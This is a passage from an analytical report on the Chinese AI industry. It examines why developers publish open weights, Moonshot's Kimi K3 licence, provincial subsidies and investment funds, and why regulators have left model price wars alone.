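This openness depends on DeepSeek keeping its prices low. Liang saw no danger from outside hosts while DeepSeek charged about six times its costs. If it charged a hundred times its costs, openness would hurt, because a host that spent twenty times as much as DeepSeek could still undercut it. Liang argued that few companies can run such a model cheaply, because small ones lack the engineers and large ones find it hard to organise them.

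The price rise in August weakened this protection. If DeepSeek's costs had not changed, it was then charging roughly 14 to 27 times what it spent, so even a much less efficient host could profit from running its models.

After DeepSeek released R1, Tencent was among the first to build it into its own consumer products, which reach far more people than DeepSeek's app. Liang told investors that DeepSeek lost no users as a result. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, points out that nobody can check the broader claim that releasing its models openly cost DeepSeek nothing, because nobody knows what it would have earned by keeping them closed.

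Liang had good reason to reassure investors, who were the most likely to worry about giving the product away. But he had already defended open source in a July 2024 interview with Yu, almost two years before DeepSeek took outside money.

### Companies that keep their best models

ByteDance is the largest exception. It has published some useful work, including the programming model Seed-Coder, a set of test questions, and UI-TARS-1.5, which reads what is on a computer screen. Its main Doubao models remain closed. This fits its business, since ByteDance already has the most popular AI app in China and its own cloud service. It does not need people to discover its models on Hugging Face, and publishing the Doubao models would give competitors the technology its app runs on.

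Alibaba opened most of the Qwen family but for a time offered the most advanced version only through its own cloud, as Interconnected notes. Customers could start with a free model and pay Alibaba for a better one. In July 2026, after K3 came out, Alibaba promised to open its largest new model too. It may have planned this long before, but keeping the best Qwen closed would have been harder to justify once customers could download an equally good model.

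Baidu changed its position the most. In a 2024 speech to staff, its chief executive Robin Li argued that "closed source has a real business model", according to Futu. He said closed models earned the money to pay for the computers and researchers that kept them ahead, and would also cost less to run than open models of the same ability. R1 seriously weakened this argument because it was both open and cheap. Baidu later published its Ernie 4.5 models, and Hugging Face interprets the release as a way to attract developers to Baidu's software and chips.

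### What the Kimi K3 licence allows

Moonshot, by contrast, added restrictions over time. When it published Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added only one condition to a standard open-source licence, requiring very large products to display the model's name. K2.5 had the same condition. With K3, Moonshot added a rule for companies that sell access to the model.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, anyone may use, copy, change and sell the model free of charge. The new rule covers "Model as a Service", which means letting others use a model with real control over what goes into it, usually through an API. A company that does this needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any twelve months. All of their revenue counts, so Amazon would need an agreement before it earned anything from K3.

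| Who uses K3 | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| A bank that runs it for its own staff | No agreement and no payment |
| A start-up that sells API access, with total revenue of $5m a year | No agreement |
| A marketplace that only forwards requests to other hosts | No agreement |
| A shopping app with K3 built into one feature | The name "Kimi K3" on screen, once the app has over 100m monthly users or $20m monthly revenue |
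| A large cloud company that sells API access | A separate agreement with Moonshot |

The rule is therefore aimed at large cloud companies, both American and Chinese. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they earned from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. It had already signed similar agreements with smaller cloud companies. In China, the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had been selling cheap programming subscriptions based on other companies' open models. According to BestHub, this is why Chinese developers began to tighten their licences, as MiniMax did with its M2.7 model.

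The 30 per cent share also makes it harder for other hosts to undercut Moonshot, because a host that keeps 70 cents of every dollar must charge about $1.43 to recover each dollar of its costs. When the weights came out, seven companies were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, and Willison noted that most charged the same price as Moonshot. The contract thus gives Moonshot some of the protection that DeepSeek hopes to get from low costs.

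Some companies that host the models add their own terms. Databricks, an American data company that offers Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids its customers from using them or their output to train a competing model. American agencies have accused Moonshot of using American models to train its own.

The new rule carries a risk for Moonshot. The American government would find it hard to forbid people from downloading a file, and the courts might not allow it. Interconnected explains that the government could much more easily block a contract between Moonshot and an American company, either under rules on transactions with foreign adversaries or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Moonshot accepted this risk to earn more from K3. A company whose main aim was to spread Chinese models as widely as possible in America would have kept the old licence.

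### Downloads and use

Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, a larger share than any other country's, according to Xinhua. People's Daily put total worldwide downloads of Chinese open language models at more than 10 billion. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because a company may download a model again every time it starts a new server, or download it once and use it for years.

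Small models also dominate download counts because they run on ordinary machines. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) page showed only about 220,000 downloads for K2 Thinking, then one of the best open models in the world. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and few customers have the hardware to run it.

The same is true of adapted models. By mid-2025 developers had built over 113,000 models on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek, according to Hugging Face. DeepSeek nevertheless had more followers on the site than any other organisation. People admired its models but could not easily retrain them because they were so large, while Qwen included models small enough for a student to work with.

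OpenRouter measures use more directly, by counting the tokens that pass through it. A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models had reached a share of roughly 30 per cent, according to IEEE ComSoc. By the summer of 2026, Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. But its customers are developers who compare many models and often choose on price. Its counts exclude what people type into ChatGPT or Doubao, what large companies buy directly from Anthropic, and what anyone runs on their own machines. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, since a dollar buys more tokens from them.

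The figures show that open weights have attracted many foreign developers to Chinese companies' models. They are much less useful for estimating how much of the world's AI work Chinese models do, or who earns money from it.

### What official encouragement adds

Commercial motives explain the pattern well, including the exceptions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had few users of their own and opened nearly all their models, while ByteDance, with hundreds of millions of users, opened few. Moonshot published its models when it was little known abroad, and began to charge large hosts once they wanted those models. A national strategy of the kind Luong describes, in which free models strengthen Chinese industry, does not explain these differences, because a government that required openness would ask ByteDance first.

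Kyle Miller, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that China is giving up some control over its models to gain speed and reach. IEEE ComSoc's usage figures broadly support his account of the result, but the companies made this decision themselves, each for its own reasons.

Chinese officials approve of open models. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Xinhua praised open models for helping poorer countries and accused Western companies of building an oligopoly. People's Daily celebrated K3.1 Pro in similar terms in November. In August Xinhua also described the K3 licence as an innovative attempt to reshape the industry's rules, so official support for openness evidently doesn't rule out charging cloud companies.

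This approval has some practical value. After R1 came out, many Chinese businesses and government bodies installed DeepSeek's models on their own systems. According to ChinaTalk, much of this was a fad. DeepSeek earned nothing from these installations, because its licence lets anyone run the models free, but they made it famous in China, and some of the organisations may later have become paying API customers. A national AI fund also put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, according to Sinocism (2026), but that was less than 2 per cent of the total. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", as Momentum Works translated it. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since the Communist Party can influence a company without funding it. Officials may also have encouraged openness in private, which would leave no public trace.

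American pressure probably does more than Chinese encouragement to keep the models open. Export controls leave Moonshot without enough chips to serve all its customers, and many foreign companies won't use Chinese servers because they distrust China. Publishing the weights gets around both problems. Without these problems, Moonshot would have less reason to give its best models away.

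## How government money and rivalry between provinces add to the competition

Public money may help explain why China has so many AI developers, although official approval does little to explain why they publish their models. Much of that money comes from provinces and cities, whose leaders are trying to outdo one another rather than the United States.

When the central government names an industry as a priority, as it did with AI in the 2017 plan, it leaves much of the spending to local officials. These officials win promotion partly by showing better economic results than their counterparts nearby, so they want results that their superiors will notice while they are still in the post. A local AI company suits them because it brings tax revenue, jobs and publicity. Each local government therefore offers its companies money, cheap computing or free offices, and is reluctant to let them fail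 while a neighbour's survive.

Suppose customers and private investors would support five developers, but ten cities each back one. Without the cities' support, five would close, merge or move into another business. Instead, all ten keep selling tokens and hiring researchers, which lowers prices and raises researchers' pay across the industry. A city that withdrew its support would lose its company while the other nine kept theirs, so no city has much reason to withdraw first.

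### What the provinces wanted

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, counts 20 AI plans that 14 provinces announced in 2015 and 2016, before Beijing issued its own in 2017. Many provinces later revised their plans and presented them as a response to Beijing's, which helped them get central money. Using Chinese documents and fieldwork, Zeng argues that AI policy is more a contest among local interests, concerned mainly with economic growth, than a national command. Four central agencies also fought over who should run AI policy.

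The provinces' targets support this. Zeng added up the 2020 targets that just 11 provinces had set for the value of their core AI industries and got 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets together were enough to meet the national one. One widely cited estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019, so local officials seem to have chosen their figures more to impress than to guide spending.

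In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh examined the wording of AI policies for evidence of the motives behind them. They collected 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022, and counted how often the new provincial AI policies and the national plan mentioned certain subjects.

| Subject | Mentions in the national plan | Mentions by all provinces together |
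|---|---|---|
| International competition | 14 | 11 |
| National security | 8 | 4 |
| Defence | 11 | 14 |

The difference is larger than it looks, because the first column covers one document and the second covers many. Most of the provincial references to defence came from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan. The governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu mentioned none of these subjects. Anhui worried about rival provinces, some of which had already published AI plans.

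Provincial governments have no army or foreign policy, so they might leave such matters to the capital even if they cared about them. The wording is therefore better evidence of what provinces want than of what they don't want. Khanal and colleagues also found that provinces wrote much more about applications and companies than about basic theory, even though the central government had made theory a priority. A province that wants factories and tax revenue gains little from a new theory of learning, because companies elsewhere could copy it.

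### When cities choose the same industries

The largest study of local industrial policy, *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025), covers every industry, not just AI. It used language models to sort about 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The models identified about 770,000 industrial policies and recorded which industries each one targeted and how. To limit errors, the researchers combined several models' answers to the most important questions, required the models to quote the passages they relied on, and checked a random sample of policies by hand.

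They then compared which industries cities in the same province supported each year. The similarity score for two cities is the number of industries they both support, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each supports. For example, two cities that each support four industries, three of them the same, score 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75. The average score rose significantly over the period.

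Cities tended to support the same industries as their provincial government. The match was closer in provinces with more cities, where more officials compete for the attention of the same superiors. Since 2013, cities have also followed the central government more closely. This fits the account of ambitious officials, since supporting an industry that superiors have already endorsed is a safe way to please them.

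Fang and colleagues also tested whether it matters how early a city supports an industry. In simplified form, they estimated:

effect of support = *a* + *b* × order

Here *order* is the city's place in the queue divided by 330, the number of cities, so it is close to 0 for the first city and 1 for the last. For new investment, *a* was positive and *b* was negative, so support attracted investment, but less of it in later cities. The number of new firms fell much less clearly, so later cities still gained many firms, but smaller ones. Revenue and profits also rose less in later cities, and sometimes fell. Early cities tended to choose industries in which they were already strong, while later ones often copied them without having the same strengths.

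The researchers describe these results as patterns rather than proof of cause, because cities may support industries that are already growing. Their data end in 2022, before the current wave of language models. They measured how many firms entered an industry, not how many survived because of public money.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Officials may want every local company to survive, but they can't always afford to save them. Zeng reports that 336 Chinese technology start-ups closed in 2019, when funding for Chinese AI companies fell by 35 per cent, although more than half of the provinces had AI plans by then. In 2024, local governments did not save 01.AI's and Baichuan's general models.

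### What governments pay for

Much of the direct help pays for renting computers. A computing voucher repays part of what a company spends at a data centre, typically 30 to 60 per cent. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* puts the usual value at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, offers up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Some governments also issue model vouchers, which help small firms buy access to existing models. These also subsidise developers, since a firm that spends its voucher on Zhipu's API adds to Zhipu's revenue.

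State investment funds handle much larger sums. In a "guidance fund", a government supplies the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the investments, often alongside private investors. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) reports that the number of these funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024. The central government also has a 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund. Provinces that want its money usually have to add some of their own, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*.

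| Support | Who provides it | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing vouchers | Provinces and cities | Usually $140,000–$200,000, up to 8m yuan in Zhejiang | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Reward for making a model open source | Hangzhou | 1m yuan | American Affairs |
| Allowance for a top recruit in any field | Shenzhen | 1.6m–3m yuan | DiPippo and colleagues |
| Guidance funds for all industries | All levels of government | Over 13tn yuan promised, about half invested | DiPippo and colleagues |
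| National AI fund | Central government | 60bn yuan | American Affairs |

At least one government, Hangzhou's, has paid for openness, with a million-yuan reward for open models. That is a small fraction of what one full training experiment can cost, so it can hardly have influenced DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are both based in the city. Hangzhou offers five times as much for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

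The terms of the funds may affect the pace of competition more than their size does. Local funds often have to invest within their own area, even if better companies are elsewhere. More than half of them have used contracts that make a start-up buy back its shares if it misses a revenue or stock-listing target. The typical fund lasts six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15. A developer that accepts these terms has to show sales and prepare a listing quickly, which gives it another reason to release models often.

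The State Council's "AI+" programme, launched in August 2025, aims to increase demand for AI instead. Its targets are 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 in six areas, including industry, consumption, public services and government. A related plan for manufacturing sets targets of three to five general industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. Because a factory can help to meet such targets with a small, cheap model, the programme supports price competition and widespread use much more than the race to build more capable models.

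### Five cities invest in Zhipu

Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight funding rounds before it listed in Hong Kong, according to prospectus figures on the share-trading service Webull. State investors were especially important in 2025. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* lists five deals by July of that year, worth about 3 billion yuan, all with investors linked to city governments.

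Caixin (2025) reported the dates of most of the deals, Reuters reported Chengdu's contribution, and TMTPost (2025) reported Shanghai's. The figures for the listings come from South China Morning Post and Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

| Date | Where the money came from | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hangzhou | Over 1bn yuan | Caixin |
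| March 2025 | Zhuhai | Roughly 500m yuan, if the total is right | DealStreetAsia |
| March 2025 | Chengdu | 300m yuan | Reuters |
| April 2025 | Beijing's AI industry fund | 200m yuan | Caixin |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | 1bn yuan | TMTPost |
| January 2026 | Hong Kong share sale | HK$4.17bn expected after costs | South China Morning Post |
| June 2026 | Planned Shanghai share sale | 15bn yuan | Caixin |

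Zhipu is based in Beijing, so four of the five cities were investing in a company from elsewhere. The cities were bidding for a share of a successful developer, which is a different kind of rivalry from each province protecting its own firms. Shanghai's deal included a partnership to build AI infrastructure in the city. A developer that can attract several cities at once has a much better chance of surviving than one that depends on its home city.

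The five cities invested when Zhipu needed money, and they put in more than the 2.36 billion yuan it lost in the first half of 2025, about the same period. Private investors might have provided the money if the cities had not, since the Hong Kong share sale a few months later raised about a quarter more than the cities had invested. But Zhipu would probably have had to accept a lower valuation or spend less on its next model while it waited. Public money seems to have supported the company until it reached the stock market, after which other investors could take over. Zhipu hoped to raise five times as much in Shanghai as the cities had invested.

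### How much reaches the leading developers

Zhipu is not typical. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pay for their models mostly from their other businesses. State bodies own "golden shares" in such companies, usually 1 or 2 per cent, but DiPippo and colleagues explain that these are for political oversight. The shares can give the state a board seat and a veto over some decisions, but they don't bring the company a meaningful amount of money.

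DeepSeek built its best-known models without outside investors, and state funds became interested once it had succeeded. In May 2026, the government's main chip investment fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside round, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. The round closed in June. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists only one state fund among the investors, the national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan.

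State-owned companies took a larger part in the second round. Company records in Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, put in about 7.7 per cent of the money. If the round came to 105.5 billion yuan, as reported, China Mobile paid about 8 billion, eight times what the national AI fund had invested in June. China Telecom, another state-owned company, also took part. These companies run their own cloud services and may simply want a share in a valuable supplier, so it would be wrong to count all their money as a subsidy.

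Vouchers hardly matter to a company of DeepSeek's size. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in seven months of 2026, and the largest Zhejiang voucher would have covered less than four hours of that spending. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also concludes that vouchers can support small specialised models but not the training of large general ones.

The national AI fund is bigger, but its full 60 billion yuan would still be less than 40 per cent of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. Other start-ups may depend on the state more than DeepSeek does. Fortune (2026) describes funding rounds of about $700 million each for Moonshot and StepFun in early 2026 as government and state-backed money for national champions. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot raised five times as much in a single round.

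Direct public money therefore probably helped one or two of the leading start-ups survive and did little to create the others. It may matter much more to the thousands of smaller AI firms that adapt models for particular industries. Those firms are customers of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they add to the competition among leading developers mainly because the developers compete for their business.

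### Planning or waste

Gregory and Hammond, however, argue in American Affairs that national direction and provincial rivalry work together. The central government sets priorities through funding, infrastructure and technical standards, and the provinces compete to carry them out. A province that has committed its own money to match a national fund also has a reason to make the investment succeed. Provinces copy one another's methods, such as vouchers, but use them for different purposes according to their strengths. Hangzhou develops models, Shenzhen makes robots, and poorer inland provinces supply electricity and land for data centres.

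Guizhou, a mountainous province in the south-west, is their best example. It has no leading AI developer, but it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. More than fifty data centres operate there, and their customers include Baidu and Tencent. Under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme that began in 2022, coastal companies can send computing work to provinces like Guizhou. The province's AI computing capacity is still modest, equal to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

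Gregory and Hammond acknowledge that Beijing did not assign provinces like Guizhou their roles. The provinces found those roles because of their rivers, weather and existing industries. Their example is good evidence that provinces can specialise, but weaker evidence that national planning makes them do it.

Other provinces have been less willing to leave data centres to Guizhou. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) found that 23 of the 31 provincial plans for the next five years include stronger or better computing infrastructure. Some of those provinces may only want to improve what they have. But if specialisation were working well, it should show most clearly in computing, because a company in Shanghai can train a model on machines a thousand miles away. Only nine provinces plan to support general-purpose large models, which suggests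 that most provinces know they cannot produce another DeepSeek.

The waste is well documented. Zeng cites a 2018 report by the consultancy Deloitte that at least 90 per cent of China's self-described AI companies were fake, and that some had adopted the label to obtain subsidies. That figure depends heavily on what counts as AI and is too old to describe today's developers. More recently, DiPippo and colleagues found that cities were competing to fund the same kinds of chip factories and electric-car projects, and that poorer provinces were short of good companies to invest in. Gregory and Hammond themselves write that local officials generally pursue the same priorities, a habit that Xi Jinping criticised in July 2025.

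Both accounts can be right about different parts of the industry. Rivalry between provinces has given AI companies cheap computing, willing investors and a choice of locations, and some of the duplicated projects will prove useful. The leading developers benefit even if the provinces do not. If Chengdu builds a data centre it cannot fill, local taxpayers bear the loss, while a start-up may get cheap computing. Specialisation is less evident among model developers, which mostly gather in a few rich cities near the best universities and make similar products.

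### Which support answers the United States

Some public support would make little sense without American pressure. The city of Beijing repays 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips but 30 per cent on foreign ones, so a company saves money by choosing Chinese chips if their price before the subsidy is less than about 17 per cent higher for the same work. Fortune reported that in April 2026, after a $2 billion acquisition by Meta, the national planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American investment without permission. That makes domestic money, including the state's, more important to them.

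The largest sums go to chips. The national chip fund's third round, announced in 2024, was 344 billion yuan, almost six times the size of the national AI fund. The first round dates from 2014, eight years before the American export controls of October 2022, so Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry. The controls made that goal more urgent. Without them, Beijing would probably still be funding the industry, though perhaps more slowly.

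Vouchers, housing for graduates and most city investment funds serve local growth. Zhuhai, which has invested in Zhipu, offers recent graduates a free first year of housing, a policy with no obvious link to the United States. Its officials would want to attract companies from Shenzhen even if China and the United States were on friendly terms. "AI+" is harder to classify. The State Council issued it soon after the White House published its own AI plan, but the document does not mention the United States or competition. Its emphasis on factories and public services suggests that growth was the main aim.

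Provincial officials can also present the same data centre as a contribution to national strength when they apply for central funds and as a source of jobs when they address local businesses. Their descriptions are therefore a poor guide to why they built it. A better test is whether they would still pay for it if the rivalry with the United States ended, and for most local spending they would.

But local governments may not be able to keep paying. Many of their funds relied on income from land sales, which collapsed with the property market after 2020. By 2023 fewer than a third of guidance funds had raised as much as they planned, according to DiPippo and colleagues, and direct subsidies to companies have fallen since about 2022. Meanwhile, the central government is taking more control of the funds and steering them towards national priorities. Local support, which depends least on rivalry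 with the United States, is therefore most at risk of running out of money.

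## How far Chinese regulators restrain the competition

Local governments may keep more AI companies in business than the market would, while the central government has spent more than a year fighting price wars in other industries. Its regulators could restrain AI developers by limiting low prices and wasteful spending, or by controlling which models they release. So far the campaign against low prices has affected carmakers and food-delivery platforms but largely not AI developers. Public chatbots need official approval before launch, but officials mainly check what the chatbots write.

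### The law on selling too cheaply

Zhang and Song write in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Beijing accepted price wars for about a decade because cheap goods and delivery jobs helped people on low incomes. It stopped accepting them in July 2025, more than a year after the first price war over AI models. Officials now hope that companies with better margins will spend more on innovation. Zhang and Song doubt this, because limits on price-cutting may also help established firms collude. The official argument is even weaker for AI, since developers such as Zhipu spent heavily on research while undercutting one another.

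A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. Article 14 bars platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, and Article 15 bars large companies from imposing unreasonable terms on small ones. Neither article is well suited to regulating model prices. Article 14 might apply if a cloud company made Moonshot sell access to Kimi at a loss, but Alibaba can cut the price of its own Qwen models without forcing another company to sell below cost.

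The Price Law is more relevant. It prohibits dumping, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors, but a regulator must first establish what the product cost to make. In October 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), its competition and pricing regulator, promised more cost investigations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Regulators Unveil Measures to Rein in Price Wars* (2025). In September 2026, they published an accounting method. Officials should use the company's own cost of making the specific product or, if they cannot calculate it, the industry average with some allowance below it. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) reports that the method covers only key industrial products.

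The government published a draft amendment to strengthen the Price Law in July 2025 and was still working on it in September 2026, when Shu Wei, a deputy head of SAMR, promised to speed it up. Shu also said regulators would investigate the costs of companies engaged in malicious price-cutting, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

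A low price does not by itself break the rules. MLex reported that a commentary in a publication linked to SAMR described the target as "low-quality, low-price" competition and urged local officials to leave legitimate discounts alone. Chen Hao, an economist at Renmin University, expects regulators to consider a company's costs, efficiency and product quality as well as its prices, according to *anti-involution enforcement gains legal teeth under competition law*.

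### What would count as a token's cost

Whether an AI developer sells below cost depends on which costs a regulator counts. DeepSeek's API and Zhipu's services both earn more than they cost to run, so neither company is selling below cost if the regulator counts only running costs.

SAMR uses a broader measure of costs for cars. Its rules count administration, financing and marketing as well as factory expenses, according to Nation Thailand's *China bans below-cost car sales to curb price war* (2026). If a regulator had done the same for AI and also counted research, DeepSeek would have had to charge about 2.5 times as much to comply without selling more, and Zhipu about 7.5 times as much. These multiples are each company's total costs (its revenue plus its loss) divided by its revenue. DeepSeek's is for the first seven months of 2026, when its costs were about 1.19 billion yuan, and Zhipu's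 is for 2025.

A rule that prices must cover training costs would stop the price war, but start-ups could hardly comply, because they have to pay for training before they have many customers. Free chatbots are a harder case. ByteDance charges nothing for most uses of Doubao and spends far more on computing than the app brings in, which is pricing below cost by any definition. But internet companies have always given services away, and a regulator would still have to show that ByteDance meant to drive out competitors.

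### What regulators did in other industries

SAMR issued the car rules on 12 February 2026. They ban below-cost prices meant to "squeeze out competitors or monopolize the market" (Fortune, 2026) and also cover price-fixing between carmakers and parts suppliers. Officials had been moving from advice to enforcement in the car industry since late 2025, according to *reinforcing efforts to curb 'involution-style' competition in the auto sector*.

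In food delivery, SAMR first summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me in May 2025, and called them back in July to ask for "rational" competition. The three kept competing despite the warnings, and Zhang and Song put their spending at over 100 billion yuan in two quarters of that year. A State Council commission opened an investigation in January 2026, and on 17 June SAMR published draft rules against "long-term, large-scale" subsidies that disrupt the market. The draft would bar platforms from selling below cost or making restaurants pay for discounts, and require them to publish details of each subsidy campaign before and after it (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*).

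Regulators had also handled 29,000 cases involving shoddy, low-priced goods by the end of August, according to 政知见 (2026). The largest fine of the year was for letting unlicensed food sellers operate, which had little to do with prices. SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms, including Meituan and the ByteDance app Douyin, almost 3.6 billion yuan in total, according to 经济参考报's *价格法修改在即* (2026).

### The summons of February 2026

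SAMR came closest to intervening in AI competition on 13 February 2026, four days before Lunar New Year, when it summoned seven companies to a meeting: Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service, Taobao Flash Sale. In a statement published the next day, SAMR told them to obey the competition, pricing, consumer and e-commerce laws, tidy up their promotions and stop cutthroat competition. The statement, as reported in *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026), did not mention AI.

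The timing nevertheless suggests that the summons was related to AI. Baidu announced a 500 million yuan promotion in late January, Tencent began giving away 1 billion yuan through its Yuanbao chatbot on 1 February, and Alibaba started a 3 billion yuan campaign for its Qwen app on 6 February. Caixin (2026) included the summons in its account of this competition. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* lists the summons under the heading of AI "red envelope" promotions, but says only that the two "may have been related".

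Food delivery is the other likely subject of the meeting. JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale were in a food delivery price war, and SAMR had already warned JD.com and Meituan about it twice. Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) treated the meeting as an extension of those warnings to e-commerce and social media. Food delivery is a weaker explanation for Baidu's presence, because Baidu is mainly a search company and was not one of the three main delivery platforms. SAMR was therefore probably concerned about both food delivery and the AI giveaways, and the giveaways were probably one reason it called in Baidu and Tencent.

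Even on that reading, the summons was a warning about promotions to consumers and did not cover the API prices that developers charge businesses. It also came late, just before the holiday the giveaways were tied to, so their ending soon afterwards would be poor evidence that the warning worked. The three announced campaigns totalled 4.5 billion yuan, less than a twentieth of what the delivery platforms had spent in two quarters.

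### Why nobody has acted on model prices

No Chinese regulator appears to have acted against a developer over the price of a model. The main measures against low prices and aggressive promotions were all aimed at other industries, or at least did not name AI.

| Date | Measure | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and July 2025 | Two summonses | Food-delivery platforms | Caixin |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Ban on selling below total cost | Carmakers | Nation Thailand |
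| 13 Feb 2026 | Summons over promotions | Seven internet companies | Cheng |
| 17 June 2026 | Draft limits on subsidies | Food-delivery platforms | Xu |
| 10 Sept 2026 | Method for calculating costs | Makers of key industrial products | Xinhua |

SAMR's review of its work in the first half of 2026 covered cars, solar panels, batteries and internet platforms, but not AI model prices (新京报, *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争*, 2026). At a press conference about AI in November, the regulator discussed technical standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

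The contrast between how regulators treated consumer subsidies and AI discounts was sharpest in June. On June 11, Beijing's city regulator summoned Alibaba's shopping sites, Douyin and others over misleading promotions during the 618 shopping festival, including subsidies that were smaller than advertised (Jiang, 2026, *As 618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price tactics*). Alibaba was selling access to its Qwen3.7-Max model at half price during the same festival. On June 16, analysts told Jiang that AI prices would keep falling. The next day, SAMR, the national market regulator, published draft rules against food-delivery subsidies.

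One possible explanation is that the government favours AI. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for publishing trillion-parameter models and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost (2026). But the government also favoured electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and regulators still acted against price wars in those industries. Favour can explain the difference only if it is stronger for AI, or if cheap tokens help the government meet other goals. The second seems likely, because the government wants factories and public offices to adopt AI quickly and low prices make that easier.

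Healthy margins are a better explanation for why regulators have not acted against low API prices. A regulator that investigated DeepSeek would find no dumping. Alibaba and Tencent may have higher costs, but punishing them for matching DeepSeek's profitable price would be awkward.

Regulators may also be waiting for weaker developers to close or merge, though no official has announced such a plan for AI. SAMR has supported consolidation in other industries. In the first half of 2026, it finished reviewing 52 mergers in industries prone to price wars, such as cars and solar panels, partly to help companies escape those price wars. Jernite and colleagues describe an almost opposite aim, arguing that Chinese competition policy tries to keep many viable companies in the market and to stop any one of them from controlling it.

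AI price cuts also hurt fewer people than price wars in food delivery or cars. SAMR justified the food-delivery rules by citing harm to restaurants and riders, and the car rules also address pressure on dealers. When Alibaba halves the price of a model, its customers save money, and the losers are mostly other developers and their investors. Those developers have more reason to raise money than to complain to SAMR.

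Developers then raised their prices without being ordered to. 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026) describes the two-year price war as over, and the shortage of computing power explains its end better than the anti-involution campaign does. If regulators had been considering action in June, they had much less reason to act by October.

Chinese regulators can act against an AI company when they want to. CMS reported that on 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore the year before, and told everyone involved to withdraw. The government was protecting Chinese technology from a foreign buyer, a concern much closer to rivalry with the United States than to involution.

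### Warnings about duplicated investment

Chinese leaders have been more willing to criticise local governments than AI companies. In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned why the provinces were all investing in the same kinds of project, including AI. A year later the NDRC's Jiang Yi warned the provinces not to rush headlong into building the national computing network, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

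The warning against duplication has had little visible effect. China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 was 2.8 times the level a year earlier, and most provinces still planned to improve or expand their share of it. Some of this growth was clearly useful, because token use was rising even faster. The warning may also have improved where data centres were built without reducing their number. But the NDRC was not asking for less investment overall. At the same briefing, Jiang cited an estimate that the network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030.

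Most provinces have no plans to support general-purpose large models, which fits Xi's warning, but they could hardly have competed with Beijing or Hangzhou anyway. This does little to restrain the leading developers and may even help them, because a province that gives up on building its own model is more likely to spend its money on theirs.

### How a chatbot gets approval

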